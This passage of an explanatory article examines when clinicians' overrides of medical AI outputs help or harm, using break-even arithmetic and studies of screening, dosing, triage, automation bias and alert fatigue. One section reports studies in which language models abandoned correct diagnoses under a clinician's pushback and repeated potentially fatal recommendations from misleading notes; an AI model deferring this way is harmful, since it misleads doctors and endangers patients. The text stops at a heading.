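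Meehl also warned that people who are allowed to depart from a formula will find exceptions like the broken leg too often. He had reason to worry, since by 1954 about 20 studies had compared statistical formulas with clinicians' judgement, and the formulas had done at least as well in every one. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) describes an experiment by Leli and Filskov on diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. A statistical rule classified 83% of the cases correctly, while experienced clinicians working from the same data managed 58%. When the clinicians also received the rule's results, they rose to 75%, but they would have done better by accepting every one of its answers.

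How many overrides are too many depends on how often the system is right. A very accurate system makes few errors for people to fix and produces many correct outputs that they could wrongly change. The broken-leg argument doesn't include a limit on overrides.

### The break-even condition

Four quantities determine whether overrides raise accuracy:

- *a* is the share of outputs that are right;
- *s* is the share of wrong outputs that people override;
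- *c* is the share of those overridden wrong outputs that people replace with the right answer;
- *f* is the share of right outputs that people override, which are the false overrides.

If nobody overrides anything, accuracy is *a*. Overrides fix a share (1 − *a*)*sc* of all outputs and spoil a share *af*, so accuracy becomes *a* + (1 − *a*)*sc* − *af*. Overrides therefore raise accuracy only if

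(1 − *a*)*sc* > *af*.

At Ashby, *a* is 0.95, so 9,500 of the month's 10,000 tracings have the right label and 500 have a wrong one. Doctors override 60% of the wrong labels, which is 300, and replace 90% of those with the right one, which fixes 270 errors. In the other 30, they replace one wrong label with another. The result then depends on how often they override labels that were right:

| | *f* = 0.02 | *f* = 0.04 |
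|---|---|---|
| Right before overrides | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Errors fixed | 270 | 270 |
| Errors made | 190 | 380 |
| Right after overrides | 9,580 | 9,390 |
| Accuracy | 95.8% | 93.9% |

Doctors who catch 60% of the software's errors still make the results worse if they also reject 4% of its correct labels, because there are 19 correct labels for every wrong one. The break-even point is rejecting about 2.8% of the correct labels, or 270 out of 9,500.

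More suspicion can also lead doctors to override correct labels. If Ashby told its doctors to be more sceptical and they caught 70% of wrong labels instead of 60%, they would fix 45 more errors a month, but a rise of less than half a percentage point in the rate of false overrides would cancel that gain.

A better system leaves even less room for false overrides. Suppose an upgrade raises the software's accuracy to 99% and the doctors' habits stay the same, with *f* at 0.02. They would now fix 54 errors and make 198, lowering accuracy to 97.6%. Habits that helped before the upgrade would now do harm, so a hospital should review its override practice whenever the software changes.

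The condition also shows why *c* matters. When an output is yes or no, rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one, so *c* is 1. With a dozen possible heart rhythms or five levels of urgency, a clinician can correctly reject the output and still choose another wrong answer, so *c* can be less than 1.

### The odds in one case

The doctor with the disputed tracing can use the same numbers. Before she looks at it, the odds that the label is wrong are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Her disagreement is evidence, and its strength depends on how much more often doctors like her disagree with wrong labels than with right ones. At Ashby, with *f* at 0.02, they disagree with 60% of wrong labels and 2% of right ones, so a contrary reading is 30 times as likely when the label is wrong. Multiplying the starting odds by 30 gives 30 to 19, so the label has a 61% chance of being wrong.

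Counting a month's overrides gives the same answer. Doctors override 300 wrong labels and 190 right ones, so 300 of 490 overrides, or 61%, are correct. If *f* were 0.04, a contrary reading would be only 15 times as likely when the label is wrong as when it is right, and the chance that the label is wrong would be 44%. The doctor might feel equally sure in both situations, so a hospital needs to measure how often its overrides are right.

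She also has to allow for the chance that her replacement label is wrong. With *c* at 0.9, her label has a 55% chance of being right and the software's has a 39% chance, so overriding is the better choice, but not by much. At this value of *c*, overriding is worthwhile only if the chance that the software's label is wrong exceeds about 53%.

A second reader helps most here. Suppose a colleague of equal skill reads the tracing without knowing what the doctor thinks. If he also disagrees with the software, the chance that the label is wrong rises to 98%. If he agrees with the software, it falls to 39%, and she should leave the label alone. These figures hold only if the two readers make their mistakes independently. If he knows her opinion beforehand, or the same smudge on the tracing misleads them both, his agreement with her adds much less evidence.

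People and software tend to make different mistakes, which is another reason to combine them. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research in which groups of several people and several AI systems made the most reliable diagnoses, though the researchers used written case descriptions rather than patients.

The starting odds of an error should be specific to the kind of output, because an overall accuracy of 95% can hide large differences between kinds. In iRhythm's test of its heart monitor, about one in three labels for fast or abnormal rhythms in the lower chambers was wrong. For such a label, a contrary reading would make an error more likely than not even if that reading were only a little over twice as likely when the label is wrong as when it is right.

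### Weighing the harm

So far, every error has counted the same, but telling a healthy patient to come back for another test is usually much less harmful than sending home a patient who is bleeding. Let *B* be the harm avoided by fixing an error and *K* the harm caused by making one. Overrides then do more good than harm only if

(1 − *a*)*scB* > *afK*.

With *f* at 0.04, Ashby's doctors fix 270 wrong labels and make 380 right ones wrong. This lowers accuracy, but it still helps patients overall if the average error the doctors fix is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as the average error they introduce.

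For a single yes-or-no output, the rule is to override when the odds that it is wrong exceed *K*/*B*. Ashby's head scans, where 60 of the 150 bleeding flags and ten of the 850 unflagged scans were wrong, show how far this moves the threshold. Suppose the hospital decides that missing a bleed is 20 times as harmful as reporting one that isn't there. The table gives how many times likelier the radiologist's contrary evidence must be when the output is wrong than when it is right:

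| Override | Outputs wrong to begin with | Evidence needed if all errors count equally | Evidence needed if a missed bleed counts 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss a bleeding flag | 40% | 1.5 times | 30 times |
| Report a bleed the software didn't flag | 1.2% | 84 times | 4.2 times |

When harm is taken into account, the radiologist should report or investigate a possible bleed that the system did not flag, even if she thinks the chance of one is only about 5%. She should dismiss a flag only when she is more than 95% sure that it is false. If only accuracy mattered, she could dismiss a flag on slight evidence but would need very strong evidence to report an unflagged bleed.

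By this standard, Ashby's radiologists dismiss flags too readily. At 20 to 1, the five bleeds they wrongly dismissed count as much as 100 false reports, which outweighs the 55 they prevented. The dismissals would be worthwhile only if the hospital considered a missed bleed less than 11 times as harmful as a false report. Adding bleeds only helped, since the radiologists found five that the system had missed and reported none that weren't there.

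The weight of 20 is a value judgement that can't be derived mathematically. A falsely reported bleed can harm patients, because doctors may withhold a blood thinner that they need. The weight should also depend on what doctors do after a flag. A false alarm does little harm if it leads only to a repeat scan, but much more if it leads straight to surgery.

### Dismissed cancers in breast screening

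The best recent evidence on real overrides comes from breast screening in the United Kingdom, where two people read each mammogram and arbitration settles their disagreements. Warren and colleagues tested what would happen if Google's software replaced the second reader. They used old mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres, so the study affected nobody's care. Twenty-two readers worked in pairs to arbitrate 8,732 cases. The researchers knew from later records which women had developed cancer over the following 39 months.

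The arbitrators considered 3,124 cases in which the software had wrongly recommended recalling a woman for more tests, and they correctly overruled it in 2,307. They also overruled it for 93 women who had cancer. About 96% of these overrides were therefore right. The overrides prevented roughly 25 unnecessary recalls for each cancer dismissed, so they did net harm only if missing one of these cancers is more than about 25 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman.

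Even that ratio may be unfair to the arbitrators, because recalling all 93 women might not have revealed all 93 cancers. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of the women. The software had correctly marked at least one cancer in 48 of them and had marked the wrong place in the other 36. If only those 48 count as missed opportunities to find cancer, the break-even weight rises from 25 to 48.

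The arbitrators were much better at recognising cancers that the original screening had found than those that came to light later, either through symptoms or at the next screening three years on. Going by the published rates, the software flagged about 330 of the 352 cancers found at the original screening, and the arbitrators dismissed only 13 of those it flagged. It also flagged about 105 of the 371 later cancers. The arbitrators dismissed 80 of these, or about three in four, which is close to the rate at which they dismissed false alarms. Their dismissals therefore did little to distinguish the later cancers from false alarms.

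This comparison is rough because cases flagged by both the first reader and the software skipped arbitration at one centre, and because the cancers found by the original screening were, by definition, ones human readers could recognise. But it helps explain why the software's early warnings had so little effect. A companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, estimated that using AI as the second reader raised cancer detection by 17.7% to 20.2% before arbitration. After arbitration, Warren and colleagues found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 7.6 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

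Earlier mammograms may have contributed to the mistakes. The software didn't analyse them, so only the reader could see that a suspicious spot hadn't changed in three years. That fact is relevant, like the broken leg, but much less decisive, because a slow-growing cancer can look the same for years. Earlier images were available for 75% of the 93 wrongly dismissed cancers, compared with 51% of all cases arbitrated with the software. We can't tell from the study whether those images caused the errors, but a reader should be wary of treating "no change" as proof that a flag is false.

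de Vries and colleagues studied a different program in live use in Aberdeen in 2023, with 10,889 women. Two people first read each mammogram without seeing the AI's output. If the AI flagged a woman whom they had decided not to recall, staff looked at her images again. This happened 1,345 times. Reviewers dismissed the flag in 1,290 cases and recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. In four of these 11, arbitrators had already considered the case before the AI's flag was revealed, and had decided against a recall. A second look with new information was enough to reverse their decision.

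The reviewers spent 30 seconds or less on most of these cases (848), and still found three of the 11 cancers that way. In just over half of the dismissals, they cited no notable change since an earlier mammogram, the same reasoning that may have misled readers in London. The 11 cancers show that it was worth reviewing the flags, but nobody knows how many of the 1,290 dismissals were wrong, because the three-year follow-up for cancers that appear between screenings is not yet available.

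### Warfarin doses and triage levels

Warfarin doses should be easier to judge, since a blood test soon shows whether the dose was right. Studies usually measure the share of time that a patient's INR stays within the target range. *Effects of computer-assisted oral anticoagulant therapy* found that dosing algorithms matched physicians. If they are equally good on average, a clinician's preference for a different dose is, by itself, weak evidence that the algorithm is wrong, though the clinician may still know something relevant about the patient that the algorithm doesn't take into account.

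*Personalised Warfarin Dosing in Children Post-cardiac Surgery* followed 26 children already taking the drug through one period in which a computer model recommended doses and another in which doctors chose them. Doctors overrode only 22 of the model's 571 recommendations (3.9%). The children spent 85.5% of the time in the target range during the model period and 80.2% during the doctor period, but in such a small group this difference could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded five children because surgery or illness had disrupted their treatment, the gap widened to 87.0% against 78.5% and became statistically significant. This exclusion matters because doctors are most likely to have a good reason to override when a patient has surgery or falls ill.

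The study compares doctors choosing every dose with a model that doctors rarely overrode. It doesn't show whether the 22 overrides were improvements. To find out, researchers would need to estimate what the INR would have been on the model's dose, or randomly assign disputed doses to the doctor or the model.

In a much larger analysis that looked at departures from an algorithm more directly, *Variation in Warfarin Dose Adjustment Practice*, Van Spall, Wallentin and colleagues (2012) used data from about 6,000 patients taking warfarin in an international trial to check how often each centre's doses matched those of a simple algorithm. For every 10% increase in matching doses, patients' time in range was about 6% higher, and the combined rate of strokes, other clots and major bleeds was about 8% lower. This suggests that many departures were unhelpful. But the researchers didn't assign centres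 to follow the algorithm, so the centres that matched it more closely may also have been better at reminding patients to take their tablets and come in for blood tests.

Some emergency department triage staff now use AI to help rank patients by urgency. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* describes an American system that predicts each patient's risk of needing critical care, emergency surgery or admission. It recommends a level from 1, the most urgent, to 5, and displays the reasons, but the nurse makes the final choice. The obvious way to test nurses' changes would be to compare the recommended and final levels with what later happened to those patients. Research on AI triage more often compares nurses and software working separately.

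Such comparisons at least show how much the value of overriding depends on the system. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* used physicians' assessments as the standard for about 1,500 children. Nurses chose the correct triage level for 53.1% of them, ChatGPT 4o for 76.1% and Grok 3 for 47.0%. If nurses had replaced every level with their own, they would have made ChatGPT's results much worse and Grok's slightly better. In practice, nurses would override selectively and could do better than this in both cases. But they would have to choose among the four remaining levels, so *c* may be well below the 0.9 of Ashby's doctors.

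In triage, the nurse's own rating is an uncertain standard for judging overrides. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* cites American data in which staff assigned the wrong urgency level in 32.2% of visits, too high in 28.9% and too low in 3.3%. If researchers treat the nurse's level as the truth, every change she makes to an AI's recommendation counts as a correct override, and they can't detect the mistaken ones. Nurses also need stronger evidence to lower an AI's urgency level than to raise it, because wrongly raising it lengthens other patients' waits, while wrongly lowering it for a seriously ill patient can be fatal.

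### Clinicians with AI compared with AI alone

Many studies report that clinicians do better with AI than without it, but this doesn't show that their overrides help. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that if the AI is more accurate than the person, the person can improve by following its advice every time. To learn whether overrides help, researchers also have to compare clinicians using AI with the AI alone.

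Liu and colleagues combined 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. Clinicians using AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, according to *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an opinion article by a hospital physician in the Hindustan Times. But fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone, and some did worse. So in most of the comparisons, always accepting the AI's output or always ignoring it would have worked at least as well as letting clinicians choose case by case.

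*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, which also summarises the analysis, reports that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. This favours showing clinicians the output while they are still deciding, although doing so makes their assessment less independent and exposes them to automation bias.

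Evidence from outside medicine is less encouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The break-even condition predicts this pattern, because a less accurate system leaves people more errors to fix and fewer correct answers to override by mistake.

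The same seems to be true of language models. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of clinicians using these models. In the studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not always do better than the model did. Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

These averages don't show that clinicians should stop overriding, because they mix careful overrides with careless ones, and experiments often give the person and the AI the same information. In a clinic, the clinician can talk to the patient, so she has more chances than in a laboratory to learn a decisive fact that the system lacks. The results do count against overriding every time she disagrees with the system, particularly when she has no extra facts and the system is more accurate than she is.

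Greater accuracy also doesn't always help patients. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies published up to October 2025 and found that most measured short-term performance on a task, not what happened to patients afterwards. In a 2026 trial in Kenya, which Hindustan Times also describes, AI improved clinicians' diagnoses but did not significantly reduce the number of patients whose treatment failed.

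## Why people override too little or too much

Whether overrides help depends on how many wrong outputs people catch and how many right ones they reject. Both rates depend on how often the system errs, how it presents its output and how much work it takes to disagree, so telling staff to be careful doesn't fix either. The same doctor can accept a wrong ECG label and dismiss a correct drug alert on the same day.

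The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before use, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, points out that this assumes people review outputs effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

### Misread heart tracings

Software has labelled heart tracings for decades, so they provide some of the oldest evidence on missed overrides. *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun, Anh and colleagues, 2004) reports a rereading of 2,298 tracings from 1,085 patients that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation. The label was wrong in 19% of the tracings, according to a later summary in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019). The physician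 who had ordered the tracing left the error in place in 24% of 382 misread cases, and the misdiagnosis changed treatment for 42% of those patients.

Hospital doctors in a later study by Hwan Bae and colleagues corrected 85% of such errors. Lindow and colleagues then found that primary care doctors in southern Sweden corrected far fewer. In the first half of 2016, the software diagnosed atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, a related rhythm, in 988 patients and was wrong about 89 of them. The doctor's own reading was on file for 77 of the 89, and 36 of those readings (47%) repeated the computer's mistake. Twelve patients started blood thinners they didn't need, although none had a major bleed on record.

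These correction rates (76%, 85% and 53%) don't show whether doctors have improved since 2004, because the hospitals, the software and the doctors' training all differed. They don't isolate automation bias either, since a family doctor may accept a wrong label because she lacks the skill to tell fibrillation from a run of early extra beats. In the nine Swedish cases where somebody consulted a cardiologist, the cardiologist corrected the label. Lindow and colleagues checked the patient records only where the computer had been wrong, so they couldn't count the right labels that doctors rejected.

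A randomised trial by Tsai and colleagues, also described by Lindow and colleagues, comes closer to isolating the effect of the output. Trainee physicians read some tracings with the computer's diagnosis and others without it. Seeing the diagnosis raised the share of correct readings from 53% to 68% when the diagnosis was right, and lowered the share from 57% to 48% when it was wrong. The wrong diagnoses led trainees to misread some tracings they would otherwise have read correctly.

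By these figures, showing the diagnosis improves accuracy as long as the computer is right more than about 38% of the time, and any system worth buying will exceed that. Hiding the output would have prevented some errors but caused a larger number of others. Automation bias is therefore a reason to change how people work with the output, but seldom enough reason to hide it.

### Why errors get through

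Someone who has seen a system get 19 out of 20 cases right has good reason to expect it to be right again. That expectation becomes a bias when it makes her look less closely or discount something she has clearly seen.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, shows how strong the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on a standard scale of how suspicious it looked. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The radiologists rated this share of mammograms correctly:

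| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. The AI was fictitious, and a run of ten correct suggestions easily creates misplaced trust, so the drop in accuracy may be smaller in an ordinary clinic.

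Language models may make automation bias more likely because they write fluently and sound sure of themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this effect plausible, though untested in the studies it found. Recent trials do show that faulty advice from these models affects trained physicians. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors received sound recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

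About 70% of the doctors chose to consult the AI's recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those whose advice contained errors. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time, against 76.1%. But both groups had AI, so part of the gap may exist because the second group didn't get good advice on three cases. Unlike Tsai's trial, this one doesn't show how far bad advice pushed doctors below what they would have managed alone.

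Bias lets some errors survive a check. People also defer more as an output becomes harder to verify, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. At Ashby, a radiologist can look at the bright spot the software flagged. A ward doctor who sees "high risk of sepsis", a life-threatening reaction to infection, may not know which blood results went into the score or how old they were. To find out, she'd have to open several other screens, and she may have 20 patients waiting.

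Disagreeing also takes more effort than agreeing. A physician can accept the findings of the heart monitor described earlier with one click, but to change them she has to work out the right answer and edit the report. In other systems, she may also have to choose a reason code or phone a colleague. Under time pressure, this extra work is most likely to deter her when she has only slight doubts, and many of the errors worth catching raise only slight doubts.

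How an error looks also affects whether people correct it. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a children's emergency department that compared summaries drafted by a language model with ones assembled from a template. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts before signing. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that the model had added without support in the record, but caught only six of the 22 abbreviations it had spelled out wrongly.

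One likely explanation is that an invented symptom looks out of place to a doctor who has just seen the child. A wrongly expanded abbreviation reads like the medical term she expects, so she has to compare it with the original note to see the mistake. Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the two groups' 117 final physician records as seriously consequential, and families understood the two kinds of summary about equally well. However, the study covered only one department, and a wrong expansion could matter more in a record that other doctors use for years.

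### The heart-sound trial

In those experiments, doctors mainly had to spot individual errors. A system can also deteriorate, for example after a software update or a change of equipment, and someone then has to notice and trust it less. A randomised study published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians would notice. Neely (2026) summarises it in *A human in the loop is not a control*.

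Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help while researchers lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. In the last block, the researchers also mismatched the audio and visual cues. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six (12.5%) remarked unprompted that the system had got worse, and 18 (37.5%) said so when asked directly.

If reliability means the share of right answers, these physicians seem to have overridden the AI too much while it was good and too little once it had failed. When the AI was right in 90% of cases, the physicians were right in 81%, so they must have rejected at least one in ten of its right answers. They would have done better to accept everything it told them. In the last block, the AI was always wrong, so every correct answer required an override, and the physicians answered correctly in 58% of cases.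 One would expect both errors from people who can't tell how good the system is.

A physician using an AI system can't easily tell how often it is wrong. She can compare its answer with what she hears when she examines a patient, but if she isn't sure what she hears, a disagreement could be her mistake or the AI's. She can't count the AI's errors unless somebody later tells her the true diagnosis.

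One group had to form its own view before seeing the AI's answer, but this technique, called cognitive forcing, didn't improve performance. In the final block, this group scored 52%, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%.

The study tested a single diagnostic skill in a laboratory, and 38% of the participants were still in training. The AI failed far more abruptly than most real systems do, although a slow decline might be even harder to notice. The 58% is hard to interpret without knowing how well the same physicians classify heart sounds unaided, since some of their mistakes in the last block may have been unrelated to deference. The researchers call their results initial evidence.

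### Why people dismiss right outputs

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention to alerts that comes from receiving too many, particularly when most are useless. It could develop at Ashby, where scanner 3 produced 40 false bleeding flags in the month. If bleeds are equally common on every scanner, scanner 3 also produced 18 correct flags, so only 31% of its flags were correct, compared with 78% on the other scanners.

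A radiologist who reads mostly from scanner 3 is right to trust its flags less, but she still needs strong evidence to dismiss one. If a missed bleed is 20 times as harmful as a false report, that evidence must be at least nine times as likely when the flag is false as when it is right. For a flag from another scanner, it must be at least 72 times as likely. She has become fatigued if she starts to dismiss scanner 3's flags on sight, or carries the habit over to scanners where most flags are right.

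Repeated warnings add to the problem. A patient who has safely taken the same two drugs for years may set off the same warning at every renewal. Dismissing it again is reasonable because the prescriber considered it properly the first time, but she also gets used to closing the box without reading it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary-care clinicians in the United States. The clinicians' likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit, and by a further 10% for every five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were repeats. Acceptance of a newly introduced reminder didn't decline over time, which suggests that clinicians disregard reminders more because of the other alerts around them than because they gradually become desensitized.

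People may also lose trust in a system after watching it make a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had volunteers choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, with a payment that depended on the result. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore err, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. The tasks were not medical, but a clinician could easily react the same way to an absurd output. Software can fail on a case that any student would get right and still outperform the clinician on cases she finds hard, so one absurd error is weaker evidence about its overall accuracy than it seems.

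Physicians also reject accurate AI suggestions that contradict their first impression and accept wrong ones that agree with it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The same physician can therefore override both too much and too little. In a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' reasoning, even though the model did well alone, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* recounts. This habit might help explain that result, but physicians can also fail to benefit because they ask the model poor questions, even if they never reject a right answer.

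### Language models that follow the doctor

A doctor who doubts her diagnosis may ask a language model for a second opinion. If she mentions what she thinks, the model's answer is likely to partly reflect her view.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published cases. Each model listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone, then received the case again with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis. The models shared at least three diagnoses with the expert in 65.8% of runs with the case alone and 93.5% after seeing the expert's notes.

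The expert's notes, which included the right diagnosis, raised the rate at which the models listed it by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of that gain presumably came from copying. Misleading notes, which left out the right diagnosis, lowered the rate by 5.4 points on average and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, the worst affected. They also proposed harmful next steps, some of which independent clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, and the most resistant configuration repeated 11.1%.

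The researchers also had a simulated clinician argue with the models. When GPT-4o had chosen the wrong diagnosis and the clinician argued for the right one, it always switched. When it had chosen correctly and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong answer, it switched 97% of the time. Its agreement is therefore almost worthless as evidence that a doctor is right. GPT-5 with reasoning switched on accepted the clinician's diagnosis about 27% of the time when the clinician was right and about 6% when the clinician was wrong. Its agreement is some evidence that the doctor is right, but it also rejects most valid corrections.

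If a model is given the doctor's opinion, its agreement is weaker evidence than a separate second reading, just as a colleague's agreement would be after hearing that opinion. The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The models differed enough that a hospital should test whichever one it uses.

### Judging before seeing the output

An obvious remedy for automation bias is to ask clinicians to commit to an answer before they see the system's, so its output can't sway that answer. This also leaves a record of their unaided judgement. The Aberdeen screening programme used this order, so it can work in a busy service, but the study had no comparison group that saw the AI's output first.

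In *To Trust or to Think*, a non-clinical study, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked volunteers to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Volunteers relied on wrong advice less when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when they were simply shown the advice with an explanation. They also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a hospital that introduces such a design should expect complaints.

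The heart-sound trial is the strongest evidence against judging first, because it tested physicians on a medical task and found no benefit. With 48 people in two groups, the 13-point gap in one block is weak evidence that judging first does harm. But an initial judgment helps only if it is good and the person is willing to keep it. A physician who is unsure what she heard can write down her guess and abandon it a moment later.

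Lopez and colleagues recommend getting a language model's independent analysis before giving it the clinician's reasoning, at least if the model tends to conform. The clinician can still write down her own diagnosis first, then give the model only the facts of the case and compare the two answers.

### Showing inputs and uncertainty

If a doctor can see what the system used, she can sometimes find the mistake herself. In one Swedish ECG tracing, a patient had been moving his left leg, and the software read the resulting ripples as atrial flutter. The signal recorded between the two arms showed no ripples, so a doctor who compared the signals could spot the error. Yet the Swedish doctors could look at every tracing and still left nearly half of the errors uncorrected. Visible inputs can give a doctor good reason to override, but only if she looks at them and knows what they mean.

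Some evidence supports showing physicians how uncertain an output is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1. Three of its recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers produced the ratings and traffic lights by averaging the judgements of three other language models. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

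Because the physicians saw both cues together, the trial can't show which one helped. Half of the cases also contained a planted error, which other models may detect more easily than a mistake a model makes naturally. If all the models miss the same mistake, the doctor sees a green light beside a wrong answer and may trust that answer more than she would with no light.

Doctors can also tell a language model that they are uncertain. Lopez and colleagues added a statement that the clinician wasn't confident in the reasoning. For GPT-5, this recovered the 10.4 points of accuracy lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of expert notes. But it didn't reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous recommendations, so a doctor shouldn't count on it when a wrong next step could kill the patient.

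### Explanations

Explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. American regulators want doctors to be able to review the basis for a recommendation, and an explanation should help them notice when it rests on a bad reason. But in a trial described in Dovetail's *Avoiding the moral crumple zone*, hundreds of clinicians used a deliberately biased tool to diagnose the cause of acute breathing problems in hospital patients, and their accuracy fell by 11 points even though the tool explained its answers. Dovetail sells software and doesn't name the study.

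In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed rare blood disorders, then tried again after seeing a model's answer, and a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, the physicians' diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning didn't reduce this effect. The physicians tended to rate the biased responses as neutral or bad, so some of them apparently noticed a problem but didn't improve their diagnosis. The estimates are too imprecise to show much more than the direction of the effect.

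Explanations differ, however, and an average can hide the useful ones. If the system writes "The rhythm is irregular and the normal small waves are missing," the doctor can check both claims against the tracing. A fluent paragraph about why fibrillation is common at the patient's age gives her nothing to check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* points out that research has mostly measured whether a model's diagnosis is right and neglected how its explanation influences the physician. Until there is better evidence, a hospital should use explanations as a guide to what to check and shouldn't assume that they prevent errors by themselves.

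### Planted test errors

Neely proposes planting known errors among the outputs that people review and measuring how many the reviewers catch. Airports have done something similar for years by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and telling screeners afterwards whether they spotted them.

Planted errors may also keep people alert. Volunteers in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If wrong outputs are similarly easy to miss when they are rare, adding a few could help. Reviewers who expect more errors may also reject more correct outputs, so a hospital should also plant some odd-looking but correct outputs and count how many of those the reviewers reject.

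At Ashby, the testers could take old head scans with a confirmed diagnosis, attach a wrong output to each, and slip them into the radiologists' queue. They would have to ensure that no planted case could reach a real patient's record, and tell staff in advance that tests occur, though not when. If the radiologists caught 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. A test of this size could reveal a review that catches almost nothing, but it would be too imprecise to rank individual radiologists.

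The trials with deliberately faulty advice show that planted errors can measure how well clinicians review a system's output. It's much less clear that routinely planting errors in a working hospital makes patients safer, and every test case takes up time a radiologist could have spent on a patient.

### Fewer alerts

If people ignore alerts because most are useless, removing the useless ones should make them pay attention to the rest. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals whose systems used the same information about drug combinations. One ranked its alerts by severity and interrupted prescribers only for the more serious ones, while the other showed them all the same way. Prescribers accepted 29% of the interrupting alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second. For the most severe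 alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%, but the first hospital's software blocked those orders, so the 100% doesn't measure attention. Other differences between the hospitals may also have contributed to the results.

Raising the threshold for alerts removes some correct ones too. Suppose Ashby raises the threshold for a bleeding flag, and this removes 30 of the 60 false flags but also five of the 90 correct ones. Radiologists find only half of the bleeds that the software doesn't flag, so about two more patients a month would go home with an unreported bleed. The change would be worth making only if having fewer false alarms led radiologists to wrongly dismiss the remaining flags at roughly half the current rate. Repairing scanner 3 would be much better, because if its rate of false flags fell to that of the other scanners, there would be about 35 fewer false flags each month and no correct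 ones would be lost.

A system can also show fewer drug alerts by not repeating a warning that the same prescriber has already considered for the same patient, unless the dose, the patient's kidney function or another relevant fact changes. Ancker and colleagues' results suggest that cutting these repeats is a good first step.

### Protected time

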